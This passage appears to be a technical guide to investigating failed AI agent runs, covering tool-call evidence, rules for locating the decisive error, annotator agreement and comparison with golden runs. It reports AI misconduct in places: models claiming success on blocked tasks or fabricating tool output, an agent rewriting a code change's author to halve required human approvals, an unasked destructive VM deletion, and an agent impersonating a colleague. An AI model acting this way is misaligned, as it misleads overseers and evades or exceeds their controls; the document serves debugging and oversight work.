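A call in the model's output is only a request. The harness may be unable to read it because of a missing comma, or a permission rule may block it. Some coding agents also cancel the remaining calls in a batch when one fails. In the run with the four secrets, the control layer blocked every attempt to read them. Counting those attempts as violations makes sense for judging the model, but not for working out what leaked. Cartagena and Teixeira also made a preliminary observation that some models reported success on tasks the controls had blocked. An investigator can check for this by matching every requested call with the harness's record of running it and with a result that has the same identifier. If either is missing, only the outside system can show whether anything changed.

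**Success without an effect.** Suppose the shop's payment tool puts each refund in a queue and immediately returns "Success". If the payment provider rejects the refund an hour later, the log will still show a successful refund, but the customer won't have received it. To catch this, the investigator has to check the provider's records directly, after the refund has had time to go through. Querying the payment tool again might only return the same "Success".

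A run can also finish the work without reporting it. ConnectOnion's *The tool finished but the turn did not* (2026) describes a test in which one agent handed a software project to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code completed the project and the files were correct, but the first agent then got stuck on a model request that never returned. Anyone who took the missing final message as a sign of failure might have run the whole job again, which in the refund example could mean paying twice.

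**Empty results that the model fills in.** A blank result could mean that a search found nothing, that a command worked silently, or that it never ran. In the terminal run that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent took the blank output of a failed command for success. A command's exit status, a number that indicates whether it succeeded, can help explain a blank result. A model can also invent the missing content. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects users' bug reports about this. In one, the model invented tool output and an instruction from the user after a batch of calls was partly cancelled or seemed empty. Bug reports can't show how common the problem is. To check a particular run, a reader can search the raw results for each specific detail the model gives, such as a number of passed tests. A detail that appears neither there nor elsewhere in the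 model's input has no recorded source.

A model can write an imitation of a tool call and its result in an ordinary message, and a viewer that displays the run as one continuous conversation can make the imitation look real. A reader can tell the two apart in the harness's log, because a real call has an identifier and an execution record there, while an invented one appears only inside a message.

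Some tool results are genuine but contain another model's prose. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* describes the first of Anthropic's examples, in which Claude Mythos 5 was investigating a faulty software release and blamed it for an alert that had gone off three and a half minutes before the release. It had taken this explanation from a sub-agent, a second agent that it had given part of the work. The main agent received the sub-agent's answer as a tool result, but that answer is no stronger as evidence than any other final report. An investigator has to check the calls and timestamps in the sub-agent's own log.

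The harness can change what passes between the model and its tools. If a tool returns 2,000 lines and the harness passes on only the first 200, a log of the full result can make it look as if the model ignored a warning on line 900. Comparing the raw result with the input to the next model call shows the cut. The harness may also repeat a request that timed out. The log could then show one refund call while the ledger has two payments, so the investigator should count the ledger entries and compare their request identifiers.

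Even the model can change during a run. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that in one test of long tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused some questions and the work passed to Claude Opus 4.8 midway. A separate log event recorded the switch, but the response did not, so an investigator who read only the responses could blame the wrong model. Checking the model's name for every call can prevent this mistake.

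An outside system such as a code repository belongs at the top of the order of evidence only for facts that the agent could not rewrite. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5 had to merge a code change that needed two human approvals because an agent had written it. The model found a trick in its own saved notes and rewrote the change to name the human user as its author, which would have reduced the requirement to one approval. A permission check blocked the attempt. If it had succeeded, the repository would have contained a false record of who wrote the code.

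To check whether the agent altered the record, an investigator can compare it with a copy that the agent has no permission to change, and search the trace for commands that touch logs, code history or permissions. Attempts to repair the damage can also alter the evidence. According to a description of Replit's rollback feature quoted in The Stack, a rollback affects the AI's conversation context as well as the database. An investigator should therefore copy the logs before anyone restores anything.

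Even a complete and accurate tool record shows what the agent did, but not why. OpenAI describes a run in which the user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find them where it looked, and ran a destructive clean-up on machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. Comparing the user's message with the calls shows that the agent went beyond its instructions. The calls alone can't show whether the model mistook these machines for the right ones or knew they were different and went ahead anyway.

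## Working backwards from the damage to the decisive step

A failed run usually contains many mistakes, and a lot of them do not affect the outcome. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, asked three computer science students to mark every error in 50 failed runs. They found 381, between seven and eight per run. Each run had only one critical error, the one responsible for the failure. The agents later repaired 205 of the other 331, and 22 more had no effect. For example, one agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision depended on the count. An investigator who stops at the first mistake in the log will often have the wrong one, so failure attribution needs a rule for deciding which mistake caused the failure.

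### The earliest mistake whose correction would save the run

The rule that many later studies start from comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the paper that introduced the Who&When collection. It works like this:

1. Let Z be the outcome of a run, with 1 for failure and 0 for success. Take a failed run τ, so that Z(τ) = 1.
2. Pick a mistake at step t. Leave everything before it unchanged, replace the mistake with a correct action, and adjust the later steps accordingly. Call the corrected run τₜ.
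3. The mistake is decisive if Z(τₜ) = 0, which means that the correction turns the failure into a success.
4. If several mistakes pass this test, take the earliest.

In symbols, the decisive step is:

`t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0 }`

The agent that acted at this step is the one that Who&When labels as responsible.

In the refund run, a note at step 3 with the number 5120 would have led to a policy check and a payment for the lamp. The agent could also have saved the run at step 4 by checking order 5120, or at step 5 by asking the customer to confirm the item. All three steps pass the test, and step 3 is the earliest. Step 6 fails it because an honest final report to the customer would not have brought back the 400 euros.

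It is hard to decide how to adjust the later steps. Zhang, Yin and colleagues adjust them "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this repairs every later mistake as well, so correcting even a harmless slip at step 1 would produce a successful run, and the rule would select that slip. The annotators avoided this by looking for the most severe mistakes, but the paper acknowledges that severity can be subjective. Under a stricter reading, only the consequences of the correction change. This fits the purpose better, but unless the agent can be re-run from that point, someone has to guess what it would have done next.

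### Rules that can select a later step

For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest one from which every possible continuation of the run fails. They also consider each agent's job. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later is supposed to catch it but doesn't, the verifier's step is decisive, because the system could still have recovered until then.

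This rule can select step 5 of the refund run. After the wrong note, the agent could still have stopped at the confirmation its instructions required before payment. Once the money had left, the run could no longer succeed. If the shop could cancel a refund within an hour, failure would not be inevitable after step 5, and the decisive step would be step 6, where the agent closed the case.

A strict test of whether a step made failure inevitable moves the label towards the last irreversible action, since an agent can in principle correct itself at any time before that. But in two of TraceElephant's three systems, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, the steps labelled decisive are concentrated early in the runs. The annotators seem to have asked whether recovery was likely, which is a looser test than whether it was possible.

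*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first unrecoverable failure. Its annotators marked every failure in a run, then chose the earliest one in the causal chain from which the agent did not recover. That may not be the step at which the agent could no longer recover. The refund agent did not recover from the note at step 3, but it could have done so until step 5.

Different rules for choosing the decisive step can produce labels far apart in the same run. Barke and colleagues discuss a Who&When run in which a team of agents had to read a PDF. The Who&When label is step 3, where the web-browsing agent could not get at the documents. The coordinating agent then gave the job to a file-handling agent, which saved the paper in one place and, at step 33, tried to read it from a path that did not exist. Barke and colleagues label step 33, because the team had recovered from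 the earlier problem. Each label is defensible under its own rule, since success at step 3 would probably have made the file agent's work unnecessary. A developer who trusts the step 3 label will improve access to web documents, while one who trusts the step 33 label will make the file agent keep track of where it saves things.

Wang and colleagues found similar differences when they compared their model's annotations with the human labels in 88 Who&When runs. The model, which had to find the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure, chose the labelled step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When it chose an earlier step, a plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption that the agents acted on at the labelled step. When it chose a later one, the agents had mostly repaired the labelled error, and a different fault caused the failure.

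### How far human experts agree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rejects the assumption that there is only one right answer to where a failed run went wrong. Three experts hired for the study read 289 logs independently and decided whether each step had helped cause the failure. If it had, they explained why and described what the agent should have done.

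| Who marked the step | Share of all marked steps |
|---|---|
| All three experts | 16.2% |
| Two experts | 27.8% |
| Only one expert | 56.1% |

Some of the disagreement came from different ideas about the right approach. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another is happy for them to start by writing code, so the two blame different steps. For this reason, In and colleagues keep all the marked steps and rank them by how many experts chose each one. For the refund, such a list could include steps 3, 4 and 5, with a reason for each.

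These figures probably overstate how much experts disagree about the main error. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so two who agreed on the worst mistake could still differ over several minor ones. When only one expert marked a step, the other two may also have overlooked it rather than disagreed, and the percentages don't distinguish between these cases.

Choosing a single step is difficult too. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent about 84 hours on 184 logs, or about 27 minutes per log. To judge a web search, for example, they had to visit the websites and check whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to retrieve it. Each expert was uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels, and the group discussed those labels until everyone agreed.

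Chen and colleagues measured how closely the TraceElephant annotators agreed before any discussion, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The annotators agreed more on which agent made the decisive error (0.72) than on the step where it happened (0.64).

Agreement also depends on the task. Qi and colleagues had three people label each of 486 failed runs and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a similar scale. Agreement on the critical step was 0.91 for customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for coding runs, which averaged 120. The customer-service runs are shorter, and their explicit rules probably leave less room for argument about what the agent should have done. In and colleagues used open-ended research questions, which an agent can approach in many ways, so a case like the refund is likely to produce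 more agreement than their percentages suggest.

A practical compromise is to name one step and also give the range of acceptable answers. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,243 failed runs of agents that search the web. Each run has an exact critical step and a "tolerance span", the smallest unbroken stretch of the log in which every decision by the agent would be an acceptable answer. For the refund, the critical step is step 3 under the earliest-correction rule and step 5 under TraceElephant's rule. An incident report can include both if each is labelled with the question it answers.

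### From the ledger back to the note

The decisive step's position in a run is hard to guess. Zhao and colleagues found that it usually came early in their terminal runs, but 45.9% of the critical errors that Liang and colleagues labelled were in the final third of the run. In Qi and colleagues' study, many also came in the middle and later parts, because the agents gathered information before making important decisions. The damage is a better place to start, since its location is known.

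The procedure below combines rules from several of these studies, and nobody has tested the combination. It uses the refund run as the example and assumes the log contains the full input to every model call.

1. **Establish the damage from the outside system.** The payment ledger has an entry for 400 euros against order 5102. The customer asked for a refund on a lamp, which the order database lists as order 5120 at 40 euros. So there are two wrong values to explain, the order number and the amount.

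2. **Find the call that caused it.** The ledger entry matches `issue_refund(5102, 400)` at step 5. The investigator should compare the time and the request identifier as well as the amount, in case another process made the payment.

3. **Trace each wrong argument back to where it went wrong.** The agent could have taken the 400 from the result of step 4 or from the order list at step 2. In both places it is the correct price of order 5102, so the amount is wrong only because the order is wrong. The number 5102 appears in the policy check at step 4, in the note at step 3 and in the order list at step 2. The list is correct, since 5102 really is the office chair. The note is the first place where the number is attached to the customer's refund.

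4. **Check whether the right value was in that step's input.** The input to step 3 contains the full order list, with 5120 beside the lamp. The agent had what it needed and wrote the wrong number, so the error began at step 3. If the right value had been missing, the investigator would have had to look further upstream.

5. **Mark every later chance to catch the error.** The result of step 4 contained the words "office chair", although the customer had complained about a lamp. At step 5, the instructions required a confirmation that the agent never requested.

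6. **Check the suspect against the other mistakes in the run.** *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* uses two tests, described below, to rule out mistakes that did not cause the failure.

The third step is easy to get wrong with a simple text search. The earliest match for "5102" is the order list, which is accurate. The investigator needs to trace the link between the number and the lamp, and that link first appears in the note.

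*Fine-MFA* (2026), a study of agents that also work with images, suggests asking whether an error like this came from misreading a value or from reading it correctly and assigning it to the wrong thing. The refund agent may have swapped two digits, or it may have thought the chair was the damaged item. The note contains only a number, so it fits both explanations, but the final report mentions a lamp, which makes swapped digits somewhat more likely. *Fine-MFA* also separates choosing the wrong target from choosing the right one and acting on another. If the note had contained 5120 and the payment call 5102, the agent would have made its mistake in carrying out the decision, and the search would have ended at a later step.

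### When to look further upstream

The fourth step of the procedure uses a rule from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026). If a step received valid inputs and still produced a wrong output, the error began there. If an earlier problem accounts for the wrong output, the error began earlier. In their checklist, Barke and colleagues similarly ask whether all the required information was already available at the step.

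A tool result needs more care, because the agent did not write it but may have caused it. Liang and colleagues blame the agent's call if it was wrong, and otherwise the first step that misread or misused the result. Their benchmark includes only errors by agents, so this rule doesn't cover a tool that returns false information in response to a correct request. An investigator has to consider that possibility too.

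| What the investigator finds | Where the error began | How it could look in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| The input contained the right value | The step under examination | The order list showed 5120 beside the lamp |
| The wrong value has no source in the input | The step under examination, which invented it | No message or tool result had mentioned 5102 |
| A tool returned the wrong value after a wrong request | The step that made the request | The agent had looked up a different customer |
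| A tool returned the wrong value after a correct request | The tool or its data | The database listed the lamp under 5102 |
| An earlier result contained the right value, but the input did not | The harness | The harness had shortened the order list |
| The user or the instructions supplied the wrong value | The user or the author of the instructions | The customer had typed 5102 |

Only the first row describes the refund run, but the faults in the other five could produce the same payment and almost the same log. Each fault needs a different repair. For example, a better model would not help if the database were wrong.

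Wang and colleagues' annotations of 95 failed runs give a rough idea of how often each type occurs. In 42% of the runs, the agent made a wrong decision despite having enough information. In 26% it invented something, such as a fact or the result of a check it had not done, and in 11% it misread or ignored a result. The remaining fifth or so began in handovers between agents, tool interfaces, defective instructions or the outside environment. The researchers expect human checking to change some of these classifications. The runs came from test tasks, so a company with unreliable databases could see a very different mix.

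### Missed chances and rival suspects

Later chances to catch the error matter because most failed runs seem to have them. In 68 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the final failure. The agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on, as when the verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

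An investigator can sort each missed chance by whether the model received the evidence and how it responded. The refund agent may have received the result of step 4 but written nothing about the chair. It may have written "this is listed as an office chair, but I will proceed", acknowledging the conflict and then ignoring it. Or the harness may never have passed the result to the model. The distinction affects the repair, because telling the model to read results carefully will not help if it never receives them.

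The other mistakes in the run also need to be ruled out. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) has a language model check whether a later step actually fixed each candidate mistake and whether an unbroken causal path leads from it to the failure. The model must support both findings with quotations from the log. It may replace its current choice of root cause only with an earlier one for which it can quote evidence.

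These are good questions for human readers too. Suppose the refund agent had first looked up a customer with a similar name, noticed the mistake and repeated the search. The wrong lookup would be the earliest mistake in the log, but it would fail the first test because a later step fixed it. A spelling mistake in the note would stay uncorrected, but it would fail the second test because nothing depended on it. The wrong order number passes both tests because no later step corrected it and it appears in the arguments of every call from the note to the payment.

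### Five points between the mistake and the damage

Zhu and Pu label five points on the path of each fault they planted. Someone investigating the refund goes through the same points in reverse.

| Point | Meaning | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The wrong value enters the run | Step 3: the note contains 5102 |
| Activation | A later step uses the value | Step 4: the agent checks the policy for 5102 |
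| First visible deviation | The run is openly dealing with the wrong thing | Step 4: the result contains "office chair, 400" |
| Symptom | The damaging action takes place | Step 5: the agent sends the payment |
| End state | The run is over and the result is wrong | Step 6: the run closes with 400 euros in the ledger against order 5102 |

The refund run ended with a cheerful message to the customer because it had no final check like the one in Zhu and Pu's benchmark. Activation and first visible deviation can fall on the same step, as they do here and throughout the benchmark. They would have fallen on different steps if the agent had passed 5102 to a tool that returned only "eligible", because the wrong item would have stayed hidden for longer.

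Confusing these points leads to predictable errors. For example, someone who looks for the first strange thing in the log will probably stop at "office chair" and blame step 4. Step 4 is a good place for an automatic check, but it does not explain where 5102 came from.

### Older methods from software debugging

Programmers have long worked backwards from wrong values, and in 1981 Mark Weiser described a way to do this called program slicing. A slice starts from a variable at some point in a program and keeps only the statements that could have affected its value. Tracing 5102 from the payment back to the note applies the same idea to an agent's trajectory. Several research systems now map these dependencies automatically.

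The comparison no longer holds when the trail reaches a model call, because a line of ordinary code reads a few named variables, while a language model reads its entire context. In principle, any earlier text in that context could have influenced the note, including an old message about a different order. Matching an order number across steps shows a likely path, but it doesn't prove that the model used it.

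Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller introduced in 1999, takes a case that works and a similar one that fails, and tests smaller and smaller parts of the difference until it finds a small change that is enough to cause the failure. Chen and colleagues list it among the traditional techniques that assume largely deterministic components. Agents do not meet that assumption, so testing each change once is not enough.

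### Failures that leave no wrong value to trace

An investigator cannot trace back from a call that the agent never made, because it has no arguments. Working back from 5102 leads to the note at step 3 but does not reveal the missing confirmation. To find an omission, the investigator has to list the requirements in the user's request and the agent's instructions, then look for the action that meets each one. Liang and colleagues use a version of this for wrong answers. They take each requirement in the question that the evidence does not support and look for the earliest step at which the agent committed itself without checking that requirement.

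Wang and colleagues describe a run in which nearly all the damage was work left undone. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where a code repository was, copy it and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply.

The agent in that run never copied the repository, so the investigator has no faulty copy call to trace back from and can instead ask what the copy required. It required a location that only Alex was supposed to provide, and the message meant for Alex had gone to the wrong person. The renamed account is separate damage, with its own steps to trace. The long wait also needs explaining, because an agent that checked the recipient after ten turns could still have completed the task.

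Value tracing is known to miss loops like this one, because agents can repeat the same unsuccessful effort without passing a wrong value from one step to the next. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore looks for loops separately. It also notes that the first mistake on an error's path is not necessarily the decisive one. Under a rule based on recoverability, for example, that mistake may not be decisive because it may have remained easy to correct for a long time.

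An agent can repair a mistake and still fail because the repair took too long. Qi and colleagues still count such a mistake as a possible cause of the failure if the repair took more than half of the run. For example, an agent that spends 60 of its 100 permitted steps in the wrong folder may then do everything correctly and still run out of steps. The final files would contain no trace of the wrong folder, so the investigator would have to check how the agent used its steps.

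Errors can also combine. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs. In eight of these, the second fault was in the harness. Suppose the shop's payment tool also had a bug that doubled every refund. If only the order number had been corrected, the customer would have received 80 euros for a lamp that cost 40. If only the tool had been fixed, the shop would still have paid for the chair. Neither repair alone turns Z from 1 to 0, so on the stricter reading of the formula the run has no decisive step. The investigator should report both faults rather than choose between them.

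### The objection to single causes

Some safety researchers object to searching for a single cause. Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in complex systems, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that systems such as hospitals and power stations have many layers of defence, so a serious accident requires several failures to combine, none of which would be enough alone. He said that naming one "root cause" misrepresents how the accident happened and mainly serves a social need to blame someone. He also warned that people who know the outcome tend to think the danger should have been obvious at the time.

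The refund fits his description quite well. The wrong note lost the shop money only because the agent also ignored the words "office chair" and skipped the confirmation, and because the payment tool accepted a refund without checking which item the customer had complained about. A report that listed only the model's miscopied number at step 3 would leave out most of what the shop could change.

Calling a step decisive identifies a place to repair the run and does not assign blame. Zhang, Yin and colleagues allow a run to have several decisive mistakes and, by convention, select the earliest as the principal cause. Correcting the note would have saved the run, even if other corrections would have saved it too. The label is useful because it gives the engineer a specific input and output to examine.

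This reply works only if people use the label that way. Who&When also names a "failure-responsible agent", and if different suppliers built the agents in a system, people could easily use that label to decide who pays for the damage. The convention of picking the earliest mistake would then have financial consequences, although nobody chose it for that purpose. Hindsight is easier to guard against. An investigator who judges each step only by the input the agent had received by then will not blame it for missing information that appeared later, although a detail such as "office chair" will still stand out more to someone who already knows about the 400 euros.

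The best place for a repair may also be somewhere other than the decisive step. The shop cannot guarantee that a model will never swap two digits, but it can program the harness to block every refund until the customer has confirmed the item by name. That check would stop this error and also one that began with a faulty database or a customer's typing mistake. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' annotations suggest that an independent reviewer who read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the problem in 74% of the failed runs, although the researchers did not re-run the agents with such a reviewer to test this.

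## Comparing the failed run with a golden run

Tracing values backwards from the damage works only if there is a wrong value to follow. An investigator who has a correct run of the same task, which engineers call a golden run, can instead read the two runs side by side from the start and look for the first difference that matters. Someone may have written the golden run by hand as a test case, or checked a real run and saved it.

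Suppose the shop has a golden run for the lamp refund:

| Step | Golden run | Failed run | Same tool | Same arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_customer` | `get_customer` | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | `list_orders` | `list_orders` | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | `save_note`: "refund order 5120" | `save_note`: "refund order 5102" | Yes | No |
| 4 | `check_policy(5120)` | `check_policy(5102)` | Yes | No |
| 5 | `issue_refund(5120, 40)` | `issue_refund(5102, 400)` | Yes | No |

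All five tool names match, but only two of the five calls also have matching arguments. The first difference is the note at step 3. A check that compared only tool names would pass the failed run, which cost the shop 400 euros.

Before step 5 of the golden run, the agent also asks the customer to confirm that the lamp is the right item, and the customer says yes. The failed run has no such exchange. The investigator has to line up the two runs' messages as well as their tool calls to notice this.

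The tool results also need comparing. Step 2 returned the same list in both runs, so the agent began step 3 with the same information but wrote something different. If the order database had been faulty, the calls would still have diverged at step 3, but the results would already have differed at step 2. In either case, the comparison only identifies a possible cause, and the shop would have to re-run the agent from that point to test whether the difference caused the failure.

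### Rules for matching two lists of calls

Software for testing agents automates this comparison, and the developer chooses how strict it should be. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has three matching rules, which ADK's *Evaluation Criteria* defines. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, offers four in its agentevals package. Some of them overlap:

| What the run must do | Name in ADK | Name in agentevals |
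|---|---|---|
| Make exactly the golden calls, in the same order | EXACT (the default) | strict |
| Make all the golden calls in the same order; extra calls allowed | IN_ORDER | – |
| Make exactly the golden calls, in any order | – | unordered |
| Make all the golden calls in any order; extra calls allowed | ANY_ORDER | superset |
| Make no calls outside the golden run; calls may be missing | – | subset |

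The similar names are easy to confuse. ADK's "any order" allows extra calls, while agentevals' "unordered" does not.

The refund run passes all five rules if a program treats its calls as one list and compares only the tool names, but it fails all five if the program also compares the arguments. The strict mode in agentevals would reject the run even without the arguments, because that mode also compares the sequence of messages, and the failed run lacks the question to the customer and the answer.

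The right rule depends on the tool. ADK recommends ANY_ORDER when the order of calls makes no difference, such as when an agent sends five search queries. Extra calls are usually harmless if they only read data. But an agent that made all five golden calls and then also refunded the chair would pass both rules that allow extra calls. For tools that pay, delete or send something, the shop should count every extra call as a failure. The subset rule instead allows missing calls, so an agent that looked up the orders and then gave up would pass.

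The score can also hide a serious mistake. ADK gives each turn of a conversation 1 if the calls match and 0 if they don't, then averages the turns. Google's *Evaluating Agents with ADK*, a tutorial about a customer-service agent, sets the pass mark at 0.8. A five-turn conversation with four correct turns and one wrong refund would score 0.8 and pass.

### Precision and recall

Two other measures give partial credit. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines precision as the share of the agent's calls that also appear in the golden run, and recall as the share of the golden run's calls that the agent also made.

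`precision = matched calls / calls made`

`recall = matched calls / calls in the golden run`

Low precision means that the agent did things the golden run did not, and low recall means that it left things out. Here are both measures for the refund and for some variations on it:

| Run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The failed refund, names only | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| The failed refund, with arguments | 2/5 | 2/5 |
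| An agent that stops after listing the orders | 2/2 | 2/5 |
| A correct refund with three extra searches | 5/8 | 5/5 |
| A correct refund that the agent pays twice | 6/6 | 5/5 |

As worded, the formula counts the second payment in the last row as a match because the same call appears in the golden run, so a run that loses money receives two perfect scores. If each golden call could match only one call in the run, the precision would be 5/6. The harmless searches would still score worse than the double payment, so these measures indicate little about how serious a difference is. They also don't show where it occurred, so an investigator has to go back to the two lists to find it.

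### Comparing arguments

By default, agentevals treats two calls as equal only if they use the same tool with the same arguments, according to LangChain. This is too strict for many values, but the developer can loosen the rule for all tools or for particular ones. Potato, a data annotation tool, has a similar feature, and its example ignores a search tool's arguments while still checking those of other tools. Doing the same for the payment tool would hide the 400 euros.

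The comparison should depend on what each value does:

| Type of value | How to compare it | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| The same value in different formats | Convert both to one format first | `40`, `40.00` and "40 EUR" |
| A value that has to differ between runs | Ignore it, or replace it with a label | The time of the call, the payment request's identifier |
| A value that selects an object | Compare it exactly | The order number |
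| Free text | Compare the meaning | The wording of the note |

Replacing a value with a label is safer than ignoring it. If an agent creates a file with a random name at step 2 and opens it at step 6, the comparison can replace the name in both runs with "file created at step 2". It then still detects when an agent opens the wrong file.

The note at step 3 combines two of these types, since it is free text that contains an order number. A measure of similar wording would miss the error. ROUGE-1, which ADK uses to compare final answers, counts the words that two texts share. "Refund order 5102" and "refund order 5120" share two words out of three, so they score about 0.67, above the 0.5 pass mark for final answers in Google's tutorial. A program should therefore extract the order numbers and compare them exactly, then compare the remaining words by meaning.

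Comparing final reports would be even less useful here, because they could match word for word. The failed agent told the customer that she had received 40 euros for the lamp, and the agent in the golden run would tell her the same.

If the only golden run is for a different customer, the order numbers won't match, but the investigator can still compare where each number came from. In the golden run, the number in the note belongs to the item the customer complained about, while in the failed run it belongs to something else.

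### Runs of different lengths

Two runs rarely have the same number of steps. For example, if the refund agent had first looked up the wrong customer and then corrected itself, the extra call would push every later call down by one, and comparing the two runs' calls by position would find no matches.

Programmers solve this problem with edit distance, which Vladimir Levenshtein described in 1965 for strings of symbols. It measures the cheapest way to turn one list into another by adding, removing or replacing items. For two runs, let `D(i, j)` be the lowest cost of aligning the first `i` calls of the failed run with the first `j` calls of the golden run:

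`D(i, j) = min { D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }`

The three options mean that the failed run has an extra call, that it lacks one, or that the two calls belong together. The penalty `c` is 0 if the calls match, 0.5 if they use the same tool with different arguments, and 1 if they use different tools. The 0.5 helps keep the two notes paired when there are extra calls nearby. The calculation starts from `D(i, 0) = i` and `D(0, j) = j` and fills in a table for every combination of `i` and `j`. Tracing the path with the lowest total penalty back through the table gives the alignment.

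For the longer refund run, the lowest-penalty alignment marks the wrong lookup as an extra call, with a penalty of 1. The repeated lookup and the order list match and add no penalty, while the note, policy check and payment add 0.5 each, for a total of 2.5. The investigator then reads the differences from the start. The wrong lookup comes first, but the agent corrected it, so the note is the first difference that matters.

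Edit distance penalises harmless changes of order, because moving a call counts as removing it in one place and adding it in another. In a run with many repeated calls, several alignments may also tie for the smallest edit distance but place the first difference at different steps. Someone who relies on the first difference should check whether another of these alignments would move it.

### The objection that many paths are correct

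A difference from the golden run is not necessarily an error. The refund agent could have checked the policy before saving the note, or not saved a note at all. Huo and colleagues make the more general point that the same request can lead to different but equally acceptable answers, so a test needs to allow legitimate variation and still detect real failures. They regard defining an acceptable trajectory as an open problem. This objection to the comparison is strongest for tasks such as software repair, where two good runs may have few calls in common.

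The simplest way to tell normal variation from a mistake is to collect several correct ("golden") runs and compare them with each other first. If some check the policy before saving the note and others check it afterwards, the order is normal variation. If all of them refund the item the customer named, a run that doesn't is suspicious. The investigator can then compare the failed run with the closest golden run by edit distance. The collection may still lack a rare but correct approach, so an unfamiliar route is only a reason to look closer.

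**Comparing final states.** Another option is to ignore the route and compare the results. Huo and colleagues cite two benchmarks that do this: τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers, and OSWorld, in which they operate a computer. Both check the state of the system after the run instead of relying on the agent's final answer. For the refund, the expected state is a ledger with one new entry, for 40 euros against order 5120. Extra searches don't affect the verdict because they don't change the ledger, but a second payment would add an entry and the run would fail.

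The final state shows that a run failed but not where. If the shop saves a copy of its systems after every step, an investigator can look for the first step after which the failed run's copy differs from the golden run's. In the refund case, this would be step 3 if the copies include the agent's saved notes, and step 5 if they include only the ledger. Comparing copies also misses mistakes that leave the right result. An agent that refunded the lamp without asking for confirmation would break its instructions and still produce the expected ledger.

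The expected state can itself be wrong. Barke and colleagues describe a failed τ-bench run in which a customer wanted a black lamp. The shop sold several, and the task did not specify which one, so the agent could not know which choice would match the reference. The annotators traced the failure to the task description. Later in the run, the agent also locked a pending order by changing it too early, but the annotators did not consider this the root cause.

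**Rules that every correct run must satisfy.** A developer can write down what all correct runs have in common instead of copying a particular run. ADK supports this with rubrics, which are statements that a language model judges as true or false of a run. One example requires an agent to look up a location's coordinates before asking for the weather there. Similarly, the refund agent's instructions require confirmation before a payment. This rule applies to every customer and every route, and a violation shows which step broke it. However, somebody has to think of each rule, and a run that satisfies them all can still be wrong.

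### AgentRx: generating the rules automatically

AgentRx, the system from Barke and colleagues' paper, uses a language model to write the rules. Microsoft, where the researchers developed it, describes four stages:

1. The system converts the log into a common format.
2. A language model generates rules from the descriptions of the tools and from the company's policy, if there is one. It can also generate rules from the run itself.
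3. The system checks the rules at each step where they apply, and records every violation with the evidence for it.
4. Another model call reads the run together with the list of violations, and names the critical step and the type of failure.

Some rules are short programs. In one run, an agent told a customer how many T-shirt options were available, and the rule compared that number with the count of available options in the latest product lookup. Other rules need a language model to interpret the conversation. One of these covers any call that cancels, changes, exchanges or returns an order. Before the call, the agent must have described the action and named the order, the customer must have agreed, and the order number in the description must match the one in the call. The model checking this rule must discard any point on which the evidence is unclear, and may report a violation only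 if the evidence is definite.

In the refund case, a rule like this would flag step 5, because the agent paid without a confirmation. It would not flag the note at step 3, which would need a different rule, such as one that compares the order number in every note with the item in the customer's complaint. A violation is therefore evidence for the judge to weigh, and the step where it appears is not necessarily the decisive one.

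The original study used 115 failed runs that people had annotated. They came from τ-bench, from Flash, an agent that investigates recurring faults in computer systems, and from Magentic-One. The table compares a language model that read the run without rules with the best version of AgentRx for each group:

| Source of the runs | Correct step, without rules | Correct step, AgentRx | Correct type of failure, without rules | Correct type of failure, AgentRx |
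|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 32.2% | 54.0% | 25.3% | 40.2% |
| Flash | 80.9% | 83.3% | 53.9% | 60.3% |
| Magentic-One | 31.8% | 31.8% | 36.4% | 37.1% |

Microsoft's announcement gives overall gains of 23.6% in locating the failure and 22.9% in naming its cause. The first figure is a relative gain, although the announcement calls it "absolute". In the table, the gains in locating the step are 21.8, 2.4 and 0 percentage points, which average about 8. The relative gains are about 68%, 3% and 0%, which average 23.6%. The 22.9% must also be relative, because the largest gain in naming the cause was 14.9 points.

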